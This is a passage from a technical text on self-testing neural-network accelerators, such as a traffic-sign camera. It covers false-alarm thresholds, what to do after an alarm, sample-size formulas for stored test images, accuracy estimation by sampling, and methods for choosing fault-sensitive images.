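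Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set tolerances this way to check neural networks running on other people's computers. They ran 50 inputs per network on four types of graphics processor, measured how much the results differed at each step of the calculation, and set the tolerances at three times the largest differences between any two processors. In a trial with 1,000 fresh inputs, healthy runs of three networks, including the image classifier ResNet-152, raised no false alarms. They also tried to force wrong answers by disturbing the calculations within the tolerances, and every attempt failed. The method requires access to the result of every step, which many commercial accelerators don't provide.

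A self-test that raises no false alarms in 1,000 runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. If 100,000 cars each ran the test at startup, twice a day, that rate would produce about 600 false alarms daily.

For very low false-alarm rates, the largest difference observed in healthy runs is an unreliable guide to setting the threshold, because it tends to grow with the number of runs. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured rounding differences in matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, on one type of graphics processor. The largest relative difference was 2.7 millionths in 500 healthy runs and 3.2 millionths in 2,000. Khosla then fitted a statistical curve to about 80 million healthy measurements and extrapolated a threshold of 3.1 millionths, meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. At that rate, 2,000 healthy runs would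 have only a 0.2% chance of containing a false alarm, yet the largest difference in the 2,000 was above the threshold, so the true rate may well be higher than intended.

The threshold also missed many errors. In simulations of random bit flips without Trojans, it detected 304 of 400 single flips in the bits that set a number's scale, and none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest-order bits. Khosla warns against reusing the threshold on other hardware.

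An earlier version of Khosla's analysis had a bug that could easily occur in a self-test. Some faults produced infinite or undefined results, and the program counted them as passes because the "greater than the threshold" comparison was false. This lowered the measured detection rate by as much as 14 percentage points. A self-test should treat any score that isn't a finite number as a failure.

### What to do after an alarm

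After a failed test, the device should first save a record of which images failed, their scores, the temperature and the software version, because reloading the network may erase both the fault and any trace of it.

After a failed test, the next step is to run it again. If random noise makes a healthy device fail one test in 1,000, and the failures are independent, it will fail twice in a row only once in a million. However, a device with an intermittent fault that is active 1% of the time will pass the second run 99% of the time. The device should therefore record every failure, even if the rerun passes, and signal that it needs service if failures accumulate. A rerun doesn't help if the reference answers are outdated, because the device will fail every time.

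If the second run also fails, the device reloads the weights from a trusted copy and tests again, because a reload may not reset the damaged part. In the proton-beam experiment of Memon and colleagues, the 39 wrong "bird" answers ended with a scheduled reload of the accelerator and its weights, but the next set of images failed to start. A failed start also followed the other case of wrong answers. They could not tell whether the original fault had survived. They note that reloading the accelerator leaves the operating system and much of the main memory unchanged, while cutting the power resets the most.

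A device that still fails should immediately enter a safe mode, which for the camera means turning off sign recognition, and report the failure to its maker and user. It can then run the diagnostic images that Meng and colleagues proposed.

How easily the alarm should go off depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Suppose the example cameras start a million times and are damaged in 100 of those starts. A tight tolerance catches 99 of the 100 but also fails one healthy start in 1,000, giving about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are real. A looser tolerance catches 90 and gives one false alarm. The tight tolerance catches nine more damaged starts but gives 999 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than 111 times as much harm as a false alarm.

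Requiring a visit to the garage for every alarm is hard to justify for a display that only reminds the driver of the speed limit, but easier to justify for a car that brakes or accelerates in response to the signs it reads. The designer can also use both tolerances. Rerunning ten images takes 20 milliseconds, so a failure under the tight tolerance can trigger a rerun and, if necessary, a reload. Only a failure under the looser tolerance switches the function off.

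## Choosing how many images to store

A test that raises an alarm when any predicted label changes needs enough images to include at least one whose label has changed. That number depends on the change rate *d*, regardless of whether a fault, ageing or a Trojan caused the change. It is easiest to calculate for images that the maker picks at random from the kind the device will see in use. Fewer images can be enough if they are well chosen (Meng and colleagues caught most of their altered networks with 5 to 20), but random ones give the designer a baseline.

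### From change rate to number of images

On an altered device, a random image keeps its healthy answer with probability 1 − *d*. The test misses the alteration only if all *n* images keep their answers, which happens with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The detection probability is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 10%, for example, two images miss the alteration 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and catch it 19% of the time. Factories use the same model for defective products. NIST uses the binomial distribution to describe the number of defective items in a random sample from a large lot, and a miss corresponds to a sample with no defective items.

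To find the number of images for a given detection probability, the designer solves the formula for *n* and rounds up:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *d*)

For 95% detection at *d* = 5%, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the test needs 59 images.

| Change rate *d* | Images for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
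| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Detecting a change rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many images, while raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. If the example camera must raise an alarm when 20% of its answers have changed, 21 random images are enough for a 99% chance of detection.

If healthy devices occasionally change an answer, the designer may want the alarm to require two changed answers. Factory inspectors have a term for this choice, the acceptance number, which *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines as the largest number of bad items in a sample that still lets the lot pass. Raising it from 0 to 1 changes the formula to

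*P* = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ − *nd*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹

If the test requires two changed labels before it reacts, it needs 46 images for 95% detection at *d* = 10%, 93 at 5% and 473 at 1%, but it gives fewer false alarms. Suppose each image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing its label in any run on a healthy device, independently of the others. A test with 299 images that reacts to any change would give a false alarm in 3% of runs. A test with 473 images that requires two changes would do so in about 0.1%.

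### Drawing from a limited pool

The first formula assumes an unlimited supply of images. If the maker instead has a pool of *N* images, *K* of which would change their answers, and picks *n* different ones at random, the detection probability is

*P* = 1 − [(*N* − *K*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

Each unchanged image that the maker picks leaves one fewer unchanged image in the pool, so the next pick is slightly more likely to be a changed one. In a pool of 1,000 images of which 10 would change, 258 images give a 95% chance of detection, compared with 299 from an unlimited supply. In a pool of 10,000 of which 100 would change, the number is 294, so correcting for the pool's size makes little difference. If only one image in the pool would change, the probability of detection is *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of images picked and *N*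 is the number in the pool.

These figures apply to changes in the pool itself. A maker who wants to know about traffic in general should use the first formula, because the pool is only a sample of that traffic.

### Why measuring accuracy takes more images

A technician could also test a device by measuring its accuracy on fresh labelled images. Suppose the healthy network is right 90% of the time and the altered one 85%. The technician accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the drop. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives an approximate formula based on the normal curve:

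*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ = 0.10 and *p*₁ = 0.15 are the two error rates, and the numbers 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and 90% requirements. The calculation is

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 362

NIST also gives a correction for approximating the whole number of errors with a smooth curve. The correction adds 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₀), or 20 images, for a total of 382.

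Comparing labels with reference answers takes far fewer images. An accuracy drop of 5 points means that at least 5% of the answers have changed, so the number needed for 90% detection is at most

*n* = ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, or 45 images

The number of images could be much smaller. If the altered network made none of the healthy network's mistakes, *d* would be 25%, and nine images would be enough.

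The difference comes from the healthy network's mistakes. On 362 fresh images, a healthy network makes about 36 errors, typically varying by five or six between samples, while the altered network makes about 54. The sample has to be large enough to separate these two ranges. When the device instead compares its label for each stored image with a reference label for that image, the healthy network's mistakes are already part of the reference and add no variation. If healthy devices always repeat their labels, the comparison also causes no false alarms.

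### Running the same images again, or new ones

The detection probability is the chance that a randomly drawn set of images reveals a given change. Once the maker has fixed the set, repeating the test cannot reveal a constant change that it missed the first time. At *d* = 1%, a random set of 30 images has a 26% chance of including at least one whose answer changed, and running the same set ten times does not raise that chance.

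If each random image has a 1% chance of revealing a change to the network, ten different sets of 30 images have a 95% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A maker with room for 300 images but time to run only 30 at startup can therefore divide them into ten batches and have the device run one batch per start, in order. If the device instead picked 30 of the 300 at random each time, any given image would have a 35% chance of not being run in ten starts.

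Testing in batches can delay detection. If only one of the 300 images reveals the change, the alarm comes after an average of five or six starts, and possibly not until the tenth. This may be acceptable for slow ageing but not for a fault that makes the camera misread most signs. However, a fault that severe will usually show up in the first batch. Even at *d* = 20%, 30 random images detect it 99.9% of the time.

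The same reasoning applies to a fleet. Suppose a bad update changes 1% of the answers in the same way in 100,000 cars. If all the cars store the same 30 random images, there is a 74% chance that none of them raises an alarm and a 26% chance that all of them do. If each car has its own random set, about 26,000 will raise an alarm. The other 74,000 will still pass, but if the cars report their results, the maker will know that something is wrong with the update. Giving each car a different set takes little extra work if the cars run identical networks on identical hardware, because the maker can record reference answers for one large pool of images and load a different selection into each car.

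For intermittent faults, the benefit of repeating the same images depends on what the fault does when it is active. Suppose a fault is active in 5% of test runs and changes 10% of answers when active. A fixed set of ten random images then has a 65% chance of containing at least one that the fault affects.

- If the fault changes the same answers every time, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 runs is also about 65%. Repetition gives the fault time to become active, but can't help if it never affects the stored images.
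- If the fault affects different images each time, every active run is a new chance to catch it. The chance of at least one alarm in 100 runs is then about 96%.

A designer who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect should vary both the images and the times at which the test runs.

### Storing images from every class

Choosing images class by class detects changes confined to one class more reliably than picking images at random. Suppose an alteration changes half the answers for one of the example camera's 43 equally common signs, so that *d* is 1 in 86, or about 1.16%. Detecting this with 95% probability takes 257 random images. Five random images from every class, 215 in all, detect it with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, compared with 92% for 215 images picked at random from all traffic.

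For a set with *n*₁ images from the first class, *n*₂ from the second and so on, the general formula is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)ⁿ¹ × (1 − *d*₂)ⁿ² × …

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the change rates within each class. If all classes are equally common, a set with the same number of images from each is never less likely to detect a change than a random set of the same size. The two are equal when the change affects every class to the same degree.

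On real roads, some signs are much rarer than others, which makes class-by-class selection more valuable. If a sign made up only 0.2% of traffic images and the network's answers changed on half of them, *d* would be 0.1%, and the maker would need 2,995 random images to detect the change with 95% probability. With five images of that sign, the maker would detect it with 97% probability.

Storing the same number of images for every class can also work less well than choosing images at random. Suppose 30% of all signs are 60 km/h limits and a fault changes the answers for a tenth of those signs, or 3% of all signs. A set of 215 random images would almost certainly reveal the fault, but a set of the same size with only five images of the 60 km/h sign would have a 41% chance of revealing it. A sensible compromise is to store a minimum number of images for every class and add some from ordinary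 traffic. In this example, adding 82 random images would raise the detection probability to 95%, for a total of 297 images.

The minimum number of images can differ between classes. Five images are enough to detect a change to half of a class's answers with at least 95% probability, and seven are enough for 99%. A designer who wants at least a 95% chance of detecting a change to a fifth of the answers for stop signs needs 14 stop-sign images.

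### What a pass proves

The detection formula also shows how large a change could still be present after a pass. If *n* random images show no change, the designer can say with 95% confidence that *d* is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large sets this is close to 3/*n*. According to Process Excellence Network, testing 1/*p* units without a failure rules out a failure rate of *p* with 63% confidence, 2/*p* with 86% and 3/*p* with 95%. For a rate of 1%, 95% confidence takes 300 units by this rule, one more than the exact figure.

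| Random images with no changed answer | Upper limit on *d* at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A camera that passes a test with ten random images could therefore give changed answers for a quarter of all signs. The limits for single classes are looser. If a set contains five stop signs and the camera's answers for all five are unchanged, the designer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of stop signs are affected.

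The 95% means that if *d* were at or above the limit, a random set of that size would pass at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the device is healthy, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has replaced the network with one that gives different answers to 1% of inputs. A pass on 300 random images lowers that chance to about 5%, while a pass on ten images lowers it only to 47%. The calculation doesn't apply if the person who altered the network knew which images the test would use.

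The limit also holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If the maker took all 300 images in daylight, a pass provides little evidence about signs at night. A set of 300 consecutive frames from one video also provides less evidence than 300 random images, since many show the same sign from almost the same angle. The maker should pick frames from different drives, places and weather.

A device's operating conditions can also lower its accuracy without any change to the network. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that VGG-19, an image classifier, was 72.7% accurate on a standard collection of photographs and 63.3% accurate on low-resolution copies of them. A self-test with stored images would pass in both cases, because the network is the same.

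*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. They ran a handwritten-digit recogniser that was about 86% accurate, then swapped the correct labels of 2 and 7 in the incoming data. Accuracy fell to 70%, but an automatic monitor that relied on the network and its training data still estimated about 87%. A second monitor, which also used rules about which digits could appear on each kind of form, estimated 68% and triggered a check in which people labelled 500 of the new inputs. That check gave an estimate of 71%. A maker who wants to know how well devices perform in service therefore needs labelled samples of recent inputs as well as a self-test.

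### Estimating accuracy with fewer labels

Labelling images takes time, and in fields such as medicine it may require an expert or a laboratory test, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a network's accuracy from fewer labels. A maker could use these methods to check a healthy network before recording the reference answers, or to estimate how much accuracy a device has lost when it fails a self-test. None of the experiments described below involved hardware faults or Trojans.

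The baseline is a simple random sample. If a network has accuracy *a* and the maker labels *n* of the *N* images in a pool, the typical error of the estimate is

√[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)]

With 200 labels, the standard error of the accuracy estimate for a 90% accurate network is about 2.1 percentage points if the image pool is very large and 1.9 points if it contains 1,000 images.

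Stratified sampling can reduce this error. The maker divides the pool into groups, labels a random sample from each and weights each group's result by the group's size. This helps most when the network is nearly always right in some groups and often wrong in others. The maker can form such groups by confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested this on many image-classification tasks with ten groups each. For the same precision, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as many on a set of car pictures, but it saved no labels on another dataset.

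A network's confidence can mislead when something is wrong with the network, which is when the maker most needs a good estimate. Li and colleagues grouped images of handwritten digits by the network's confidence and took 80% of their sample from the fifth with the lowest confidence. With normally trained networks, this reduced the number of labels needed by 60% to 80%. They then trained networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped. These networks learned the swap and made confident mistakes, and the method needed roughly three to four times as many labels as simple random sampling.

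The maker can avoid much of this risk by sampling from each group in proportion to its size, as Fogliato and colleagues recommend. In their analysis, this stratified sampling is never less precise than simple random sampling. Taking more images from groups where the maker expects more errors can be even more precise, but when those expectations were wrong, it did worse than simple random sampling in some of their tests.

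*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, which instead looks directly for errors. It picks the first image at random. After that, it usually favours images that the network seems likely to get wrong, for example because the network's confidence is low, and otherwise picks one at random. To correct for this uneven selection, it gives less weight to errors on images that it was more likely to pick.

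On a digit recogniser with 99% accuracy, 200 random images contained an average of two errors, while 200 images chosen by DeepEST using confidence contained about 45. The network often looked perfect under simple random sampling, with no errors in 18 of 30 small samples. The formula for a miss gives a similar rate for samples of 50 images, 62% of which would contain no errors. DeepEST can give a maker examples of a network's mistakes, but these are mistakes of the healthy network, not changes caused by a fault.

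A sampling method that finds many errors may still estimate accuracy imprecisely. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, using between 50 and 800 labels. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of the 24 comparisons in their summary, and simple random sampling was in 12. DeepEST was never among the three most precise, though it was often among the best at finding errors.

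More recent work also found that complicated methods can be less accurate than simple ones. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated such comparisons on 17 models that classify computer code, using 200 labels. The typical error was 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points with simple random sampling and 4.9 to 9.6 points with DeepEST. Two stratified methods had errors of 1.9 to 3.4 points.

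A newer method uses a second network to reduce the number of correct labels needed. The second network gives every image in the pool a provisional label, and a small number of correct labels are then used to adjust the result. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, tested this on two large collections of small pictures with up to 500 correct labels. They estimated the tested network's average loss, a measure of error that also takes confidence into account. Their method was more precise than simple random sampling in all but one setting, where the two were about equal. An older method that chose images by their expected loss was less precise than simple random sampling on both collections.

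For most makers, stratified sampling in proportion to group size is the best choice, because it is easy to check and carries little risk. To measure the accuracy of a device that has failed its self-test, the maker can run the same images through a healthy copy of the network and group them by that copy's confidence, so the grouping doesn't depend on the damaged device.

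## Picking sensitive images from existing data

The maker can pick sensitive test images from an existing collection, such as the network's training pictures. An image is sensitive if even a small change to the network's weights changes the network's output for that image. A set of sensitive images can be much smaller than a random set that detects the same fault.

### Why images near a decision boundary change first

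A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, where the top two class scores are equal. A fault in the weights moves the boundaries, so images close to a boundary may end up on the other side.

Suppose a tiny network only distinguishes 60 km/h signs from 80 km/h signs. It measures two features of the picture, *a* and *b*, and computes the gap between the two class scores as 2*a* − 3*b*. It labels the sign 60 if the gap is positive and 80 if it is negative. The table shows what happens to three images, all with *b* = 1, when a fault changes the weight on *a* from 2 to 1.8 or 2.2.

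| Image | *a* | Healthy gap | Gap with weight 1.8 | Gap with weight 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 60 | 4.0 | +5.0 | +4.2 | +5.8 |
| Borderline 60 | 1.6 | +0.2 | −0.12 (now 80) | +0.52 |
| Borderline 80 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.48 | +0.08 (now 60) |

The clear image keeps its label until the weight falls below 0.75. A 10% change is enough to flip the label of one of the borderline images. Which one flips depends on the direction of the change, so the maker should store images from both sides of a boundary.

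If a fault changes the network's answers on 1% of ordinary images, a self-test needs 299 randomly chosen images to detect it with 95% probability. If the same fault changes the answers on 30% of borderline images, nine borderline images are enough, provided that their answers change independently. Answers for images near the same decision boundary often change together, so a real set may need more.

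### Finding sensitive images by simulating faults

The most direct way to find sensitive images is to damage copies of the network and see which labels change. Meng and colleagues chose their sets of 5 to 20 images like this. They simulated three types of fault:

- Random faults flip each bit of each weight with the same small probability.
- Top-bit faults flip the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights. Meng and colleagues call this the worst case and use it to represent an attack.
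- Drift multiplies each weight by 1 + *β*, where *β* is a random number from a normal distribution.

A fault map records which weights or bits a simulated fault corrupts, and how. Meng and colleagues generated 20 maps for every combination of three fault types, four levels of weight precision (from 8 to 16 bits) and seven fault rates (from 0.05% to 5%), for a total of 1,680 maps. Running the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a network with each map applied takes 16.8 million classifications.

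The sensitivity of an image to one type of fault is the share of fault maps that change its label:

*S* = (maps that change the label) / (all maps tried)

The general score then adds up the image's sensitivities to the three types and subtracts their standard deviation *σ*:

*GS* = *S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ − *σ*

Subtracting *σ* favours images that react to every type of fault. An image with sensitivities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.8. One with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has the same sum but scores only 1.28, because it would never reveal the third type.

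Meng and colleagues tested the highest-scoring images on 540 new maps, five for each combination of three fault types, four precisions and nine fault rates from 0.01% to 5%. They concentrated on rates up to 0.1%, where detection is hardest. For VGG-16, the miss rate fell from 5% to 2% as the number of images grew. With only 60 maps at each fault rate, that is a difference of about two damaged networks. Cifar-Net, a smaller network, needed 20 images for a low miss rate at a fault rate of 0.01%, but faults that rare hardly affected its accuracy. Meng and colleagues recommend 15 images as a compromise between a low miss rate and a small image set.

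Their method for diagnosing the type of fault was much weaker. It used five images for drift and five for top-bit faults, each with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 to its own type and at most 0.6 to the others. They found no images sensitive only to random faults, so "random" was the default diagnosis when neither set reacted strongly. The diagnosis was right 61% of the time for Cifar-Net and 59% for VGG-16, compared with a third for guessing. For Cifar-Net it recognised every case of drift, but it mistook 46% of random faults for drift and 44% of top-bit faults for random ones. This diagnosis is of little use if the device reloads all its weights after any alarm.

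The method used five more images to estimate how severe the damage was. Mild damage tends to change a label to the one the healthy network ranked second, while heavy damage often changes it to one ranked much lower. At a fault rate of 0.05%, the method rated all the damage as low. Above 1%, it rated most of the damage as medium or high, but by then the network was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing among ten classes.

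### Scores that need only a healthy network

Simulating faults takes a lot of computing, and the maker has to repeat it for every new network. Searching for images that the healthy network classifies with low confidence takes less computing. Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 in *Monitoring the Health of Emerging Neural Network Accelerators with Cost-effective Concurrent Test*. They first considered storing images for the boundary between each pair of classes, but ten classes have 45 such pairs, and the example camera's 43 classes have 903. An image about equally close to all the boundaries can replace many of these images, so they picked the 50 images whose class scores had the smallest standard deviation.

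Meng and Yang, in *Exploring Image Selection for Self-Testing in Neural Network Accelerators*, compared five ways of selecting images without simulating faults. In the table, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest outputs, *w* is a weight stored in *Q* bits, and *L* is the loss used in training.

| Method | Formula or procedure | Images it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | Smallest gap between first and second choice |
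| Flatness | 1 − *p*₁ / (sum of all positive outputs) | Largest share of the output on classes other than the first choice |
| Gradient | Sum over all weights of max[0, (−2*w* − 1)/*Q* × ∂*L*/∂*w*] | Loss most likely to rise after a bit flip |
| Gradient and gap | Gradient score / (1 + top-two gap) | High gradient score and small gap |
| Neuron coverage | Repeatedly add the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered; break ties by total activation | Together activate every neuron |

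The top-two gap and flatness can rank images differently. If the network gives one image 49% for its first choice and 48% for its second, the gap is 1 percentage point and the flatness is 51%. If another image gets 22% and 17%, with the rest spread over eight other classes, the gap is 5 percentage points and the flatness is 78%. The first image ranks higher by gap because it is closer to one boundary, while the second ranks higher by flatness because it is fairly close to many.

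The gradient score combines the average change that a bit flip makes to a weight with that weight's effect on the loss. In the usual format for signed whole numbers, flipping all the bits of *w* gives −*w* − 1, a change of −2*w* − 1. Dividing this by the number of bits, *Q*, gives the average change from a single flip. One flip can change an 8-bit weight of zero by as much as 128, but the upward and downward changes nearly cancel, so the average is only −1/8. Weights near zero, which are common in trained networks, therefore contribute very little to the score. This may be one reason it did worse than the simpler scores in most of the tests.

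Meng and Yang tested VGG-16, with 15 million weights, and ResNet-20, with 270,000, on CIFAR-10. Both stored their weights in 8 bits and were about 91% accurate. Each score selected 20 images, while neuron coverage needed 18 for VGG-16 and 12 for ResNet-20. They also tested a set of images from the earlier fault-simulation method. Each test used 40 fault maps at each fault rate, and a changed label counted as a detection. The results for random faults were as follows, with VGG-16 before the slash and ResNet-20 after it:

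| Selection method | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 30% / 60% | 55% / 85% | 62.5% / 100% | 92.5% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Flatness | 45% / 85% | 72.5% / 95% | 80% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gradient | 22.5% / 15% | 37.5% / 24.5% | 37.5% / 70% | 72.5% / 100% | 77.5% / 100% |
| Gradient and gap | 47.5% / 60% | 80% / 70% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
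| Neuron coverage | 0% / 0% | 0% / 12.5% | 0% / 15% | 10% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 25% |
| Earlier fault simulation | 0% / 0% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 12.5% | 5% / 15% | 7.5% / 17.5% |

(The 24.5% is probably a misprint, since 40 maps can only give multiples of 2.5%.)

Flatness is the most practical choice. It was the best method for ResNet-20 and only slightly worse than the combined score for VGG-16. The combined score requires a gradient for every weight and every candidate image, whereas flatness requires only the network's normal outputs. A company that can't see the weights of a network it has bought can still calculate flatness if the device reports class scores.

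Even the lowest fault rate, 0.05% of the weight bits, flips about 60,000 bits in VGG-16 and about 1,100 in ResNet-20. The flat images still missed more than half of these cases in VGG-16. Because so many bits were flipped, these results provide little evidence about detecting a single flipped bit. The sample is also small. With 40 detections out of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

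Top-bit faults were easier to detect:

| Selection method | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Flatness | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gradient | 60% / 75% | 85% / 90% | 82.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gradient and gap | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
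| Neuron coverage | 0% / 0% | 12.5% / 10% | 35% / 20% | 67.5% / 40% | 80% / 65% |
| Earlier fault simulation | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 5% / 15% | 25% / 17.5% | 30% / 22.5% |

These faults are a poor guide to how well the images would detect a backdoor, although they are meant to represent malicious attacks. At the lowest rate, the simulation corrupts about 7,500 randomly chosen weights in VGG-16. Someone planting a backdoor wants clean images to keep their labels, but random corruption on this scale changes them. Meng and colleagues did not test a backdoor or a hardware Trojan in either study.

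### How a good set can stop working

The last row in the tables shows the most worrying result. Images chosen by fault simulation detected nearly all the damaged networks in the 2021 study. In the follow-up, they detected only three of 40 VGG-16 networks (7.5%) and seven of 40 ResNet-20 networks (17.5%) with 1% random faults.

Meng and Yang blame a change of software. The earlier simulations ran in Keras and the later ones in PyTorch. Both are common tools for building neural networks, but they differ in how they quantize weights, which means converting precise weights into the low-precision numbers that the device stores. If the rounding differs, the boundaries move, and an image that was close to a boundary may no longer be.

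This is probably not the whole explanation. VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.32% in the 2021 study and 90.87% in the follow-up, so the two studies may well have used separately trained copies. The boundaries of such copies would differ much more than rounding could explain. ResNet-20 wasn't in the 2021 study, and Meng and Yang don't say how they chose its images.

Even images that had lost all their special sensitivity should do as well as random ones. For 20 random images to catch a fault only 7.5% of the time, the fault would have to change the network's answer on about one ordinary image in 250. That seems too few for a fault that flips about 1.2 million bits, and the flat images caught the same faults every time. The new network's answers to the old images may have been unusually stable, or the comparison may have contained an error. A set of random images would have helped to settle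 this, but the follow-up didn't include one.

After retraining, compressing or converting the network, a maker should test a set of sensitive images again before reusing it. Recording new reference answers is not enough, because a healthy device would pass the self-test even if the images could no longer detect faults.

Moving from simulated faults to real defects could cause a similar loss. Serlis, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core*, criticise existing tests of AI chips for relying on "abstract and unrealistic fault models". They simulated broken and shorted connections in the memory cells of a chip that stores weights as electrical resistances. Many defects changed the output only for certain combinations of inputs and stored weights, and a short on one control line never changed it. Random bit flips don't reproduce these patterns, so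 a high detection rate for bit flips may not carry over to such a chip.

### Selecting images that use more of the weights

A borderline image can still miss a fault if the faulty weight does not affect the network's output for that image. Many networks set negative values inside a layer to zero, which cuts some weights off from the output for a given image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, therefore chose images that together cover as many weights as possible. An image covers a weight if a small change to that weight would change the output, meaning that the gradient of the output with respect to the weight is not zero.

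Test images can cover every neuron without using every weight. For example, one image might activate a neuron in the third layer and another image a neuron in the fourth. If no image activates both, the test never uses the weight that connects them. This gap may have contributed to the poor results for neuron coverage in Meng and Yang's experiment. They suggest another cause, that the method can use up its few images on neurons that hardly matter.

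In the network Luo and colleagues tested, an average CIFAR-10 training image covered 36% of the weights, while an image of random noise covered 12%. They started with the training image that covered the most weights, then repeatedly added the image that covered the most remaining weights. Ten images covered 78% and 20 covered 82%, but going from 20 to 10,000 added only about 4 percentage points. Even the whole training set left about 8% of the weights uncovered, so they added synthetic images to reach the rest.

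They then altered the weights 10,000 times in each of three ways. Two were deliberate changes meant to cause wrong answers, and the third was random noise. On the CIFAR-10 network, ten images chosen for weight coverage detected 80% to 82% of the changes, compared with 40% to 53% for ten chosen for neuron coverage. With 50 images, the rates were 95% to 97% for weight coverage and 83% to 91% for neuron coverage. The weight-coverage sets could include both real and synthetic images, so the results don't show how well selecting existing images works on its own. The deliberate changes make this a better test of tampering than random top-bit faults, but none of them added a backdoor activated by a trigger.

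Porsia and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Ahmed and Tahoori chose test images by recording how much each training image's loss changed whenever training adjusted the weights. They kept the images with the largest total changes, on the theory that images that needed a lot of adjustment would also be sensitive to faults. In simulations with three networks, 16 images were enough to detect every case of weight variation, and 64 were enough for permanent faults. The loss changes can only be recorded during training, so a company that buys a finished network cannot collect them.

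Borderline images also work for spiking networks, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses, or spikes. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks images by the difference in spike counts between the top two classes. It is one of the few studies to test selected images on actual hardware, using a chip that recognised the symbols on playing cards as well as two simulated networks. About ten of the highest-ranked images detected nearly all the faults that affected accuracy. Porsia and colleagues put the number needed for complete detection at around 30. Later work generates inputs instead of selecting them. *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) does this for spiking networks, and *Compact Functional Test Pattern Generation for DNNs Using Evolution Strategies*, by Gheshlaghi, Moussa and colleagues, does it for conventional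 ones.

### Why a sensitive set cannot measure accuracy

If the example camera gives different labels to 12 of its 20 borderline images, the maker knows that something has changed but not how many signs the camera now misreads on the road. The same 12 changes could come from a fault that affects 2% of the camera's answers on ordinary images or one that affects 20%.

Counting correct answers on these images doesn't help. When two labels are almost tied, the healthy network may choose the right one only about half the time, so a changed network can gain nearly as many correct answers as it loses.

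The maker can't correct the result by weighting the images either. DeepEST, the error-seeking method from the previous section, can correct for uneven selection because it gives every image a known chance of being picked. If the maker takes the 20 most sensitive images out of 10,000, the other 9,980 had no chance of being picked, so the set contains no information about how the network handles them.

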